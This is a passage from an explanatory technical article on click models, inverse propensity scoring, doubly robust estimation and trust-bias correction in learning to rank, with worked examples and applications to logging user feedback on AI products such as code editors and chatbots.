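Chapelle and Zhang also used EM for their own model, with an extra calculation because each examination depends on earlier ones. They chose $\gamma$ by trying several values, and 0.9 predicted clicks best. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 was only slightly worse and reduces the fitting to counting. Users then stop only when satisfied, so they must have examined every result down to their last click, and that click must have satisfied them. Suppose a result appears at or above the last click in 400 searches, is clicked in 100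 and is the last click in 60. Its attractiveness is then about $100/400 = 0.25$ and its satisfaction rate about $60/100 = 0.6$. This shortcut treats everyone who leaves after a click as satisfied, much as some developers treat a user's silence as success.

### How the models compared

Chapelle and Zhang tested the models on 58 million search sessions from the UK. They hid every session in which a given page came first, fitted each model to the rest, and used it to predict how often users would click that page when it ranked first. Their own model was the most accurate. The cascade model did better than the position-based one, even though it could use only sessions with exactly one click.

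In searches for "myspace", users clicked www.myspace.com 97% of the time when it came first, but 11% when it came second, below the British version of the site. A variant of the position-based model, which adds the effects of page and rank instead of multiplying them, predicted only 21% for first place because the 11% lowered its estimate of the page's relevance. Chapelle and Zhang's model predicted 95% because it accounted for the British site above being an excellent result.

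A model can predict clicks well without identifying good pages, so they also ranked pages by each model's estimates and compared the order with ratings by professional editors. They scored each ranking with NDCG, which is higher when the pages that editors rated best are nearer the top and has a maximum of 1.

| Ranking based on | NDCG for the top five |
|---|---|
| Additive position model | 0.705 |
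| Cascade model | 0.730 |
| Dynamic Bayesian network, attractiveness only | 0.744 |
| Dynamic Bayesian network, attractiveness and satisfaction | 0.748 |
| Conventional ranking with hundreds of signals | 0.795 |

Estimates from clicks alone came fairly close to the conventional ranking. But satisfaction added almost nothing to attractiveness, and the difference between 0.744 and 0.748 was not statistically significant. One reason was that the model ignored clicks on other parts of the page, including the link to the next page of results, so it treated a user who tried one result and then went to the next page as satisfied. When the researchers included these clicks, which could show what users did after a disappointing result, the score rose to 0.765, and leaving out satisfaction now lowered it significantly, to 0.756.

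The model still disagreed with the editors on 20% of pairs of pages. Some disagreements were about what users wanted. People who searched for "adobe" mostly clicked the link to Acrobat Reader, while editors preferred the company's home page. Other disagreements reflected reputation, as when users searching for "travel insurance" favoured well-known insurers over small specialists that the editors considered more relevant.

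The choice of model also affects any later correction for position. *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation* (2020) found that a ranking method that used the position-based model did considerably worse when simulated users followed the cascade model.

### What plays the part of rank in AI products

Some AI products offer several answers to the same request. If a code editor shows alternative completions one at a time, the programmer sees the second only after passing over the first. This is close to a cascade, and the editor can also record which alternatives it displayed. If a chatbot shows two drafts side by side, the log doesn't show whether the user read both, and someone who likes the first may never read the second. As in the experiment with reversed results, a user may also pick a draft only because the other is worse.

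A sentence's position in a long answer corresponds to a result's rank on a search results page. If people read answers the way they read search results, many will stop once they find what they need, and some will never scroll. In a large code change, rank corresponds to the order in which the review tool lists the files. Reviewers may read the first few files carefully and skim the rest.

A click on a search result applies only to that result, but a user who accepts a long answer or merges a code change accepts all of it, including the parts they never looked at. Consider a hypothetical reviewer who always examines the first of ten files but examines the last only 20% of the time, notices 90% of the errors in the files they examine, and merges the change unless they notice an error. The reviewer merges a change with one error 10% of the time if the error is in the first file and 82% of the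 time if it is in the last, since $1 - 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.82$.

Missing examination therefore biases accepts in the opposite direction from clicks. A good search result that nobody examines gets too few clicks, so a click model raises the estimate of its quality. The correction for accepts would have to lower the estimate, because a faulty file gets too many accepts when nobody examines it.

A reviewer's comments and edits are a better match for clicks, because a reviewer can rarely comment on a line without looking at it. A developer could model the probability of a comment on a file as the probability that the reviewer examined it multiplied by the probability that they saw a fault in it. The cascade also applies here, because a reviewer who finds a serious mistake in the second file may send the whole change back without opening the ninth. The lack of comments on the ninth is then no evidence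 that it is correct.

Coding tools have rough counterparts to attractiveness and satisfaction. A programmer who presses Tab after a glance has found the completion attractive, and one who still keeps it an hour later is probably satisfied with it. Measuring both would help a developer find completions that look good and then disappoint, but not those whose errors go unnoticed. Suppose a neatly written function with an undiscovered bug attracts 90% of programmers, a correct but clumsy one attracts 50%, and each satisfies 90% of those who accept it. Chapelle and Zhang's formula gives the faulty function 0.81 and the correct one 0.45.

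## Correcting for how outputs were presented: inverse propensity scoring

A log contains reactions only to what the old system displayed, in the positions where it displayed it. If result A was always first and result B second, the log doesn't directly show how users would have reacted to the reverse order. Counterfactual learning to rank, a branch of search research, estimates this from old logs. Its main tool is inverse propensity scoring (IPS), which weights each click by one divided by its propensity, the probability that the user examined the item given how the system displayed it.

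Survey researchers use the same idea. If young people are half as likely as everyone else to answer a poll, the pollster can count each young respondent twice.

### The estimator

Suppose result $u$ appears $n$ times, and on the $i$-th appearance it is at rank $k_i$. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the user clicks it and 0 otherwise. As in the position-based model, $\beta_k$ is the probability that a user examines rank $k$, and $\alpha_u$ is the probability that a user who examines the result clicks it. The IPS estimate of $\alpha_u$ is

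$$\hat{\alpha}_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{\beta_{k_i}}.$$

A user clicks the result at rank $k_i$ with probability $\alpha_u\beta_{k_i}$, so the expected value of the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\alpha}_u] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\alpha_u\,\beta_{k_i}}{\beta_{k_i}} = \alpha_u.$$

On average, then, the weighted click rate equals the click rate we would see if every user examined the result.

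The proof needs three assumptions. Every relevant item must have some chance of being seen, because if $\beta_k$ is zero there are no clicks to weight. We must know the propensities, and they must depend only on things we have recorded, such as rank. And users must not click on items they haven't examined.

Here is an example with two results, each displayed 1,000 times.

| Result | Rank | Propensity | Clicks | Weighted clicks |
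|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 100 | 125 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 30 | 150 |

A has more than three times as many clicks, but B would have had more if everyone had examined both. The conclusion depends on the propensities. If users actually examined second place more than 24% of the time, A would be the better result.

We can use the same weights to score a ranking that no user has seen. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims and colleagues score a ranking by adding up the ranks of its relevant results, so a lower total is better. Each click adds the clicked result's rank in the new ranking, divided by that result's propensity in the old one. With raw clicks, keeping A first scores $100 \times 1 + 30 \times 2 = 160$ and putting B first scores $100 \times 2 + 30 \times 1 = 230$, so the old order looks better. With weighted clicks, the totals are 425 and 400, so the new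 order scores better.

Unclicked results add nothing to these totals, so we need propensities only for clicked results. The method also works if every query is different, because it weights individual clicks instead of estimating each result's quality from repeated searches. That matters for AI products, where two users rarely send the same prompt.

Real users also click on irrelevant results. Suppose a result is relevant to a share $R$ of users, and that users who examine it click with probability $h$ if it is relevant to them and $m$ if it isn't. The expected weighted click rate is then

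$$hR + m(1-R) = m + (h-m)R.$$

This no longer equals $R$, but it still rises with $R$ as long as $h$ is larger than $m$. Joachims and colleagues use this argument to show that, given enough data, noisy clicks still lead to the best ranking if $h$ and $m$ are the same for all results.

In the earlier equation for accepts, $s-f = e(h-m)$, IPS corrects for differences in checking ($e$) but doesn't change $h-m$, so it doesn't help if careful readers can't tell whether an answer is right.

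### Training on weighted clicks

Weighting came to search in stages. *Learning to Rank with Selection Bias in Personal Search*, from Google, studied searches of private collections such as a user's email, where clicks are too sparse for ordinary click models. It weighted whole queries, because queries whose relevant results were far down the page often got no clicks and dropped out of the training data. Joachims and colleagues instead weighted each click and built the weights into a ranking support vector machine (SVM), which learns to score results from features of the query and the document.

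The ranking SVM tries to put each clicked result above every other candidate for the same query. Let $\phi(x, y)$ be the features of result $y$ for query $x$, and let $w$ be the weights that the SVM learns. The loss for a click on result $y_j$ with propensity $q_j$ is

$$\frac{1}{q_j}\sum_{y \neq y_j}\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - w\cdot[\phi(x_j,y_j)-\phi(x_j,y)]\bigr).$$

Each term is zero if the clicked result scores at least 1 higher than the other candidate, and grows as that margin shrinks below 1. The factor $1/q_j$ is the only change from an ordinary ranking SVM. It makes a click in a position that users examine 10% of the time count as much as ten clicks in a position that users always examine.

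The researchers first tested this in simulation, using a Yahoo dataset in which people had judged the relevance of each document. They trained a ranker on 1% of the judgements and simulated users clicking on its results. The simulated users examined rank $r$ with probability $1/r$ and clicked every relevant result they examined, along with one in ten of the irrelevant ones. About a third of all clicks were on irrelevant results.

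As the number of clicks grew, the weighted SVM approached the quality of one trained on all the human judgements. The unweighted SVM hardly improved, because collecting more clicks doesn't remove their bias. When the researchers raised the noise until almost 60% of clicks were on irrelevant results, the weighted SVM's advantage increased. On small datasets, though, the unweighted SVM was better.

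They also trained the SVM with wrong propensities. Overestimating the small ones did little harm, and the SVM still did better than one that ignored position. Underestimating them could be harmful. If users examine a position 10% of the time and the developer assumes 20%, each click there counts five times instead of ten. If the developer assumes 1%, each click counts a hundred times, and a few accidental clicks can dominate training.

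The researchers ran the live test on a search engine for scientific articles. They estimated propensities from a week of experiments and trained both SVMs on about 7,200 clicks collected over three weeks. They then compared rankers by interleaving, which merges two rankings into one list and counts the clicks on each ranker's results.

| Weighted SVM compared with | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
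| The existing hand-tuned ranker | 87 | 48 | 83 |
| The unweighted SVM | 95 | 60 | 102 |

Both differences are statistically significant, though the samples are small. Interleaving puts the two rankers' results in similar positions on the page, so position can't easily explain the difference. But the test still counts clicks, so a ranker that favoured misleading titles could also win.

### Where the propensities come from

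The developer has to estimate the propensities because they depend on what users look at, unlike the probabilities in an ordinary experiment, which the developer sets. Relative propensities are enough to compare items, because doubling all of them halves every weighted count and leaves the order unchanged. Estimating the share of users who would accept an output requires the absolute propensities.

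The most direct method is to shuffle the top results at random for a small share of users. Each shuffled position then holds results of the same average quality, so differences in click rates between positions must come from attention. Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, measured how much shuffling worsened search results on two Google services, one for email and one for stored files. They used mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the clicked result, which is 1 if users always click the first result and 0.5 if they always click the second. Shuffling the top three email results lowered it by 13.9%, and shuffling the top five file results lowered it by 31.0%.

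Swapping two results does less damage to the ranking than shuffling them all. Wang and colleagues swapped neighbouring results half the time and compared the clicks in the two places. Swapping the first and second results lowered mean reciprocal rank by 6.8% for email and 12.4% for files, while swaps further down made no significant difference. Multiplying the click ratios between neighbouring places gives the propensity of any place relative to the first. If second place gets 60% as much attention as first, and third gets 80% as much as second, then third gets 48% as much as first. The estimates agreed closely with those from full shuffling.

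For their live test, Joachims and colleagues instead swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 places. This directly compares each place with the first, but sometimes moves the best result far down. The least-examined place had a propensity of about 0.12 relative to first place.

A developer may not need new experiments. Many companies have already run several rankers, often in A/B tests that assign users to versions at random. If one ranker puts a document first and another puts it third, the effect is the same as deliberately swapping it between those positions. Suppose 600 users see such documents in first place and 120 click, while 300 others see them in third place and 15 click. The click rates are 20% and 5%, so third place gets a quarter of the attention that first place does.

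Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, call this intervention harvesting. Their AllPairs estimator combines evidence from every pair of places and adjusts for how often each ranker ran. It assumes that all the rankers received the same mix of queries. An A/B test ensures this, but if the company used the rankers one after another, users or their needs may have changed in between.

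They tested AllPairs on a search engine for scientific papers, sending half of about 53,000 queries to a swap experiment and half to three unaltered rankers. Only 7% of documents had the same rank in all three. The AllPairs estimates were mostly within the swap experiment's confidence interval, and their own interval was narrower. On Google Drive, the two rankers in an A/B test returned the same top five for 75% of queries, so those queries could not be used for the estimates. With 877,689 queries in total, the estimates were still close to those from swaps.

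The last method uses ordinary clicks from a single ranker. Wang and colleagues adapted expectation-maximisation, the procedure for fitting click models, to private email, where the same document rarely appears in several positions for the same query. Their version predicts relevance from features of the query and document, so it only requires similar documents to appear in different positions.

On email, a ranker trained with propensities from this method improved mean reciprocal rank by 1.95% over one with no correction. Swap-based propensities improved it by 2.14%. On stored files, neither correction made much difference. However, when Agarwal and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the earlier study, tried the same method on Google Drive data, they got propensities quite different from those in their swap experiment.

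The likely weakness is the model of relevance. When users don't click, the method has to estimate whether they missed the result or didn't want it, and if the model predicts relevance badly, the method will wrongly attribute the difference to position. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows how this can happen with two-tower models, which also learn relevance and position effects together. In a simulation, the ranker that produced the log used 136 features of each document, but the two-tower model had only 100 of them. The two-tower model's position estimates were wrong, and the error grew as the rankings became less random.

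| Method | Cost to users | Main assumption beyond the position-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the top results | High | None |
| Swapping pairs | Lower, except at the top | None |
| Comparing past rankers | None beyond the original tests | The rankers received the same mix of queries and often disagreed |
| Expectation-maximisation with features | None | The relevance model is accurate |

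A developer who has already run A/B tests should probably start with those and use a small swap experiment as a check. Using each position's average click rate as its propensity is worse than any of these methods. It exaggerates position bias, and in simulations by Demsyn-Jones it produced worse rankings than no correction.

Propensities also go out of date. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) criticises separate randomised experiments for this reason and proposes learning the propensities and the ranker together. Using a single propensity for each rank also treats every user as average, an assumption that *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) finds throughout earlier work. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) relaxes it by letting propensities vary with search context as well as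 rank. For example, someone looking for one known document may well stop sooner than someone exploring a topic.

### When a few clicks carry too much weight

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one sample. If a result always appears at rank $k$, weighting multiplies the variance of its click rate by $1/\beta_k^2$. In the example with A and B, B's weighted count of 150 has a standard error of about 27, compared with 12 for A. The difference is 25, with a standard error of about 30, so 1,000 displays are too few to conclude that B is better. With 10,000 displays and the same click rates, the difference would be 250 with a standard error of 93, which is fairly convincing evidence that B is better.

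Demsyn-Jones points out that a single click can push a new item to the top. Suppose users always examine first place but examine last place only 2% of the time. A result gets ten clicks from 99 appearances in first place and one click from a single appearance in last place. IPS counts that last click as $1/0.02 = 50$ clicks, so the estimate is $(10 + 50)/100 = 60\%$, although only about a tenth of users clicked the result when it was in first place. Dividing all the clicks by the expected number of examinations gives a more sensible $11/(99 + 0.02) \approx 11\%$. In his simulations, raw click rates sometimes produced better rankings than IPS when data was scarce.

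The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces every propensity below a threshold $\tau$ with $\tau$. No click can then count more than $1/\tau$ times. With a threshold of 0.1, the click in last place would count ten times instead of 50.

Clipping reduces variance but brings back some of the bias. If we clipped at 0.4 in the first example, B's weighted count would fall from 150 to 75, and A would be ahead again. Clipping at 1 would give us the raw clicks. Researchers often lower the threshold as they collect more data, because they then need less clipping. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, finds it surprising that so many researchers in the field prove their estimators unbiased and then use clipped, biased versions in experiments. He adds that real behaviour rarely fits the assumed model and that nobody can estimate propensities perfectly.

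### Combining clicks with predictions

Another way to reduce variance is to predict the missing reactions. Doubly robust estimators use a model to predict how relevant each result is, then correct those predictions with weighted clicks. Without the correction, any mistake in the model would distort the ranking. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, developed the approach for systems such as online advertising, where a log shows results only for the actions the system chose. They proved that the estimate is accurate if either the predictions or the model of how the old system chose its actions is good.

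Their method can't be applied directly to position bias, because it needs to know which items users examined. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, uses the probability of examination instead. Let $\hat{R}_u$ be the predicted relevance of result $u$ and $\hat{\rho}_u$ its propensity after clipping. Leaving out a correction for trust bias, the estimate is

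$$\hat{R}_u + \frac{1}{n\hat{\rho}_u}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(c_i - \beta_{k_i}\hat{R}_u\bigr).$$

The sum is the number of clicks the result received minus the number we would expect if the prediction were right.

Consider a result that 30% of users would want, shown 1,000 times in a position that only 1% of users examine. We expect three clicks, but could easily get two or four. Suppose we clip the propensity at 0.05 and the model predicts a relevance of 25%, which implies 2.5 clicks.

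| Clicks | IPS | Clipped IPS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 24% |
| 3 | 30% | 6% | 26% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% | 28% |

IPS is right on average but varies widely. Clipped IPS and the doubly robust estimate are both steady, but clipped IPS is far too low, while the doubly robust estimate is close to the truth. The doubly robust estimate does well mostly because of the model's prediction. If the model had predicted 5%, three clicks would have raised the estimate only to 10%. Oosterhuis proves that, with correct propensities, the doubly robust estimate has no more bias or variance than IPS if each prediction is between zero and twice the true relevance.

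The two methods also differ on results that the old system never displayed. IPS gives them a score of zero because they have no clicks, and the new ranker ranks them last. The doubly robust method uses the prediction instead.

Oosterhuis compared the methods in simulations where users saw only five results at a time. The next table gives, for the Yahoo data, the expected number of clicks per page on results that users wanted. The original ranker scored 1.483, and a ranker trained on the true relevance of every document scored 1.628.

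| Training signal | 10,000 pages | 1 million pages | 1 billion pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw clicks | 1.495 | 1.498 | 1.500 |
| IPS | 1.486 | 1.552 | 1.590 |
| Predictions alone | 1.542 | 1.594 | 1.616 |
| Doubly robust | 1.548 | 1.602 | 1.623 |

The doubly robust method did better with a million pages than IPS did with a billion, and also did so on the two other datasets. Its advantage was smaller when users could see the full ranking, and IPS caught up at around ten million pages. With 10,000 pages or fewer, the doubly robust method sometimes did poorly because it relied on predictions from a badly trained model.

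The simulated users behaved exactly as the click model assumed, so these results are close to a best case. When Oosterhuis gave the methods propensities that ignored differences between the five places, all of them did much worse, although the doubly robust method still outperformed IPS.

### What an AI product has to record

Besides counting accepts, anyone who uses these methods on an AI product needs to record, for each reaction, what the system displayed, where it appeared, what appeared beside it, and the probability of displaying it that way.

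The log should include the request, the model version, the exact output displayed, and the alternatives that the system generated but did not display. If a code editor hides suggestions that programmers would probably reject, the log contains no reactions to them, and weighting can't create any. The editor could display a random 2% of these suggestions anyway and count each reaction 50 times.

The bias models that Hager and colleagues describe use device type and an item's height on the screen as well as its rank. For a chatbot, useful details include whether a paragraph was visible without scrolling and whether the interface had collapsed part of the answer. For a code review, they include the order of the files and which ones the reviewer opened. A file the reviewer never opened has a propensity of zero, so there is no need to estimate it, but the reviewer may not have read every file they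 opened.

The neighbouring outputs matter because users compare them. Joachims and colleagues store the full set of candidates with every click because their SVM is trained to rank the clicked result above the others. If a chatbot shows two drafts and the log keeps only the one the user chose, nobody can later tell how good the rejected draft was.

The probability is the easiest of the four to forget. A system that randomises has two probabilities to combine, the chance that it puts an item in a given place and the chance that users examine that place. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) defines an item's propensity as the average chance of examination over all the rankings the system might have displayed:

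$$\rho_u = \sum_k \pi_0(k \mid u)\,\beta_k,$$

where $\pi_0(k \mid u)$ is the probability that the old system put item $u$ at rank $k$. Suppose a review tool lists the test files first in 20% of reviews and last in 80%, and reviewers always examine the first file but examine the last only a quarter of the time. The propensity of the test files is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$. If reviewers comment on them in 40 of every 1,000 reviews, we would expect comments in 100 if everyone examined them.

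As with click models, this works for comments but not for the decision to merge, which also covers files that the reviewer never examined.

Search engines can sometimes recover display probabilities later by counting how often each document appeared in each position, as Oosterhuis and Hager et al. each did in simulations. An AI product usually can't, because it writes a new output for each request and the same one seldom appears twice. The system should therefore save the probability when it makes the choice, even if it only records that the two drafts were in random order. Developers should also record any hand-written rules that affected the display, such as always listing security warnings first. Hager et al. give undocumented business rules as an example of information that influenced past rankings but is missing when someone tries to correct for its effect.

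## When propensity correction fails: trust bias and missing variation

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) corrects for results that users never looked at. It assumes that users who do look at a result judge it the same way wherever it appears. But users may take a high rank as the search engine's recommendation and click a result partly because it came first. This effect is called trust bias. IPS can't correct for it, because it affects users who did look at the result.

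### Clicks that come from trust

Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, added trust to the position-based model. Users examine rank $k$ with probability $\theta_k$. If the result there is relevant to them, they then click it with probability $\epsilon^+_k$, and if it isn't, they click it anyway with probability $\epsilon^-_k$. For a result that is relevant to a share $R$ of users,

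$$P(C=1) = \theta_k\left[\epsilon^+_k R + \epsilon^-_k (1-R)\right].$$

The two click probabilities correspond to $h$ and $m$ in the earlier model of noisy clicks, except that they can now differ between ranks.

The researchers fitted this model to Gmail and Google Drive searches from two weeks in May 2018. Users who examined a relevant result clicked it about as often at rank five as at rank one, but users who examined an irrelevant result were much more likely to click it near the top, especially in Google Drive. The paper gives these probabilities only relative to one another, so we can't tell what share of all clicks was mistaken.

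In a live test in Gmail, with about 100 million queries per method, correcting for trust bias raised the click-through rate by 0.33% (± 0.28 points) over IPS with propensities estimated by swapping results. But a ranker trained with the same fitting procedure and no correction for trust bias gained 0.26% (± 0.40), so the test doesn't show that modelling trust caused the improvement. The test also measured success by clicks, which trust inflates.

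### Subtracting before dividing

We can rearrange the click probability as

$$P(C=1) = \alpha R + \beta, \qquad \alpha = \theta(\epsilon^+ - \epsilon^-), \qquad \beta = \theta\epsilon^-.$$

In the click models, the same letters stood for attractiveness and examination. A function of this form is called affine, and its graph is a straight line. The added term $\beta$ is the click rate of a result that no user finds relevant.

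Suppose result A always appears at rank 1 and result B at rank 5.

| | A, rank 1 | B, rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Examination, $\theta$ | 1 | 0.3 |
| Clicks if relevant, $\epsilon^+$ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Clicks if irrelevant, $\epsilon^-$ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| True relevance, $R$ | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| $\beta$ | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Click rate | 0.70 | 0.1665 |
| IPS estimate | 0.70 | 0.555 |
| Affine estimate | 0.60 | 0.65 |

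IPS divides each click rate by $\theta$ and puts A first, although more users want B. Other weights wouldn't solve the problem. A weight $w$ turns the click rate into $w\alpha R + w\beta$, which equals $R$ for every result only if $w\alpha = 1$ and $w\beta = 0$, and no weight satisfies both unless $\beta$ is zero.

Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020), therefore subtract $\beta$ before dividing:

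$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i - \beta_{k_i}}{\alpha_{k_i}}.$$

For A this gives $(0.70 - 0.4)/0.5 = 0.60$, and for B $(0.1665 - 0.03)/0.21 = 0.65$. The calculation is the Rogan-Gladen formula for accepts again, with $f = \beta$ and $s = \alpha + \beta$, but each rank has its own pair of rates.

Agarwal and colleagues had instead multiplied each IPS weight by $\epsilon^+/(\epsilon^+ + \epsilon^-)$, the chance that a click is on a relevant result if half of all results are relevant. In the example, the estimates become 0.485 for A and 0.493 for B, which narrowly puts them in the right order. But a result that nobody wanted would score 0.28 at rank 1, about the same as a result at rank 5 that 30% of users wanted.

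The affine correction also uses non-clicks. At rank 1 in the example, a click counts as 1.2 and a non-click as −0.8. Search researchers often discard searches without clicks. Agarwal and colleagues did so, and *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025), which uses clicks from the Chinese search engine Baidu, keeps only sessions with a click in the top ten. With the affine correction, discarding these searches would remove negative terms and make every result look better than it is.

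### Finding the two parameters

The correction depends on accurate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If a developer used 0.3 instead of 0.4 for $\epsilon^-$ at rank 1, the estimate for A would be $(0.70 - 0.3)/0.6 = 0.67$, and A would be ahead of B again. *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov, 2021) shows that collecting more clicks does not remove such errors.

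Shuffling results doesn't provide these parameters, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. It yields one average click rate per rank, which mixes attention with trust. If the average result in the example had a relevance of 0.5, users would click 65% of the time at rank 1 and 13.5% at rank 5. The ratio is 0.21, while the true propensity is 0.3. Using this ratio as the propensity in IPS would raise the estimate for B from 0.555 to 0.80, turning an underestimate into an overestimate.

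Following individual results from one rank to another reveals more. With the example's parameters, the click rates $c_1$ and $c_5$ of any result at ranks 1 and 5 satisfy

$$c_5 = 0.42\,c_1 - 0.138.$$

A developer who had seen many results of varying quality at both ranks could fit this line without knowing how relevant any of them were. On the line, B's click rate of 16.65% at rank 5 corresponds to 72.5% at rank 1, which is higher than A's 70%. So swaps can recover the right order even with trust bias. They can't recover how relevant each result is, because the developer can't tell from the line that a click rate of 40% at rank 1 means the result is worthless.

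Vardasbi and colleagues developed a method that needs neither parameter. They look at the distribution of click rates among all results at one rank. If each result is either relevant or not, the rates form two clusters, which at rank 1 in the example would lie near 90% and 40%. Results in the upper cluster are probably relevant. In simulations, rankers trained on these estimates did at least as well as those trained with the affine correction.

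The method needs many displays of the same result. After 100 displays, the two clusters are easy to tell apart because chance moves a click rate by only three to five percentage points. After one display, every result's click rate is either 0% or 100%.

### When clicks don't follow a straight line

In *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, Oosterhuis asked what user behaviour this kind of correction could ever handle, whereas most researchers assume a model of behaviour and then look for a correction that works for it. IPS and the affine estimator both turn each click or non-click into a number that depends on how the item appeared, then average the numbers. He proved that such an estimator can be right on average only if the click probability is an affine function of relevance. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must also not depend on the item's relevance, because the developer would then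 need to know the relevance to estimate it.

The cascade model meets these conditions because $\alpha$, the probability that the user clicked nothing higher up, depends only on the other results. The conditions fail when a user compares all the options and picks one. Suppose people choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the total relevance, and that its rivals have a combined relevance of 0.5. An option with relevance 0.25 then gets 33% of the choices, one with 0.5 gets 50%, and one with 1 gets 67%. Each doubling of relevance adds only 17 percentage points, so the probability of being chosen is not a linear function of relevance.

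This situation arises when a chatbot asks users to choose between two drafts. The developer can still fit a model of how users choose, but Oosterhuis found no general guarantee that such a model recovers the right values.

The result matters less for a single output that is either right or wrong. Users accept right outputs at one rate and wrong outputs at another, and a straight line can always be drawn through those two points. Finding the two rates is still difficult.

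### Results that stay in one place

Oosterhuis gives an example in which even perfect knowledge of the click rates isn't enough. Users see four results in two different orders, and the position-based model holds exactly, with no trust bias.

| Rank | First order | Click rate | Second order | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.90 | B | 0.80 |
| 2 | B | 0.64 | A | 0.72 |
| 3 | C | 0.40 | D | 0.20 |
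| 4 | D | 0.05 | C | 0.10 |

If everyone examines rank 1, then A has a relevance of 0.9, B has a relevance of 0.8, and 80% of users examine rank 2. C is twice as relevant as D, but its relevance could be 0.8 if half of users examine rank 3, or 0.4 if all of them do. Both fit the click rates exactly, so we can't tell whether C is as good as B or half as good. We could tell if C or D appeared once at rank 1 or 2.

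Hager and colleagues explain in *Unidentified and Confounded?* that, in general, the data can separate relevance from attention only if all ranks are connected. Two ranks are connected directly if the same result has appeared at both, or indirectly through a chain of such links. Oosterhuis's example doesn't meet this condition, because ranks 1 and 2 are connected only to each other, as are ranks 3 and 4.

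They also proved that the developer can approximately recover the position effects using similar documents instead of identical ones, provided that documents with nearly the same features appear at different ranks and the model gives similar documents similar scores. In idealised simulations, this worked even when the old ranker never varied its order. In practice, the more features the model uses, the less likely any two documents are to match closely, but leaving out features that the old ranker used distorts the position estimates, as in the simulation described earlier.

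That error is related to a puzzling result from other researchers, who had found that two-tower models got worse as the ranker that produced their training data got better. They blamed confounding, because a good ranker puts relevant documents at the top, so a model can't separate the effect of rank on clicks from the effect of relevance.

Hager and colleagues showed that a good ranker does no harm by itself if the model can represent users' behaviour exactly and the ranks are connected. It does harm only when the model is wrong about documents that the old ranker tends to put in particular places. Some of the earlier evidence is explained more simply by how the simulations sorted documents. They used expert ratings, which the documents' features can't fully predict, so the simulated ranker relied on information that the model could never learn.

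A partial remedy was to weight each display by one over the probability that the old ranker would put that document at that rank. This reduced the old ranker's influence when its order was partly random, but made no difference when the order was fixed. The model's original mistakes remained in both cases.

### The Baidu tests

Most evidence for these corrections comes from simulations or from tests that count clicks. Baidu released a rare dataset that lets researchers test them against expert ratings instead. It contains 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022 and ratings of documents for about 7,000 queries. Baidu's researchers found that, overall, common corrections did no better than training on raw clicks, but a random order scored higher than all of their models.

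Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, repeated the comparison more carefully. They removed the placeholder entries that made up more than a fifth of the documents, trained a better language model to represent the text, and tuned every method. Four ways of measuring position bias gave similar estimates, so the bias was clearly present.

The experiments tested the corrections with three kinds of training: predicting each click separately, comparing all the results on a page (listwise), and LambdaRank, which gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. The table shows how well the rankings matched the expert ratings, measured by DCG, which is higher when highly rated documents are near the top.

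| Method | Raw clicks | Corrected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Each click separately | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66 |
| Listwise | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| LambdaRank | 8.23 | 8.22 |

A random order scored 6.69. Changing the kind of training made far more difference than correcting for position, and plain IPS made the simplest kind worse. The corrections did capture something real about user behaviour, since they consistently improved predictions of clicks, but they hardly improved the rankings as judged by experts.

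BM25, a keyword-matching formula from the 1990s that uses no clicks, scored 9.54. In another set of tests, the models scored at most 7.81 even with the BM25 score as one of their inputs, so training on clicks produced a worse ranking than BM25 alone.

Much of BM25's lead could be because the models had little training in rejecting bad documents. Users had clicked only on results in Baidu's top ten, whereas the experts also rated documents ranked much lower. Users and experts may also disagree about what is relevant, in which case the clicks aren't necessarily the problem. The tests corrected only for position bias, not trust bias, and they involved one search engine and no live users.

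De Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, tested whether confounding was to blame. They estimated how Baidu's ranker had ordered results and confirmed that its ordering was better than chance, as the theory of confounding requires. But two published remedies for confounding lowered the two-tower model's score from 0.375 to 0.369 and 0.366 (out of 1). Training on raw clicks also gave 0.366. The two-tower model also did no worse on queries that Baidu's ranker already handled well.

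A model trained on a much smaller set of expert ratings scored 0.539. Its training and test data came from the same experts and the same mix of documents, which gave it an advantage. Still, its lead over the click-trained models was largest on queries that Baidu's ranker handled badly. Perhaps Baidu had never displayed the best documents for those queries, so nobody could click them.

These results suggest that developers shouldn't treat better predictions of user behaviour as evidence of quality. I don't think they refute the successful tests of IPS in email and article search, because those tests measured whether users clicked more.

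### From rankings to single answers

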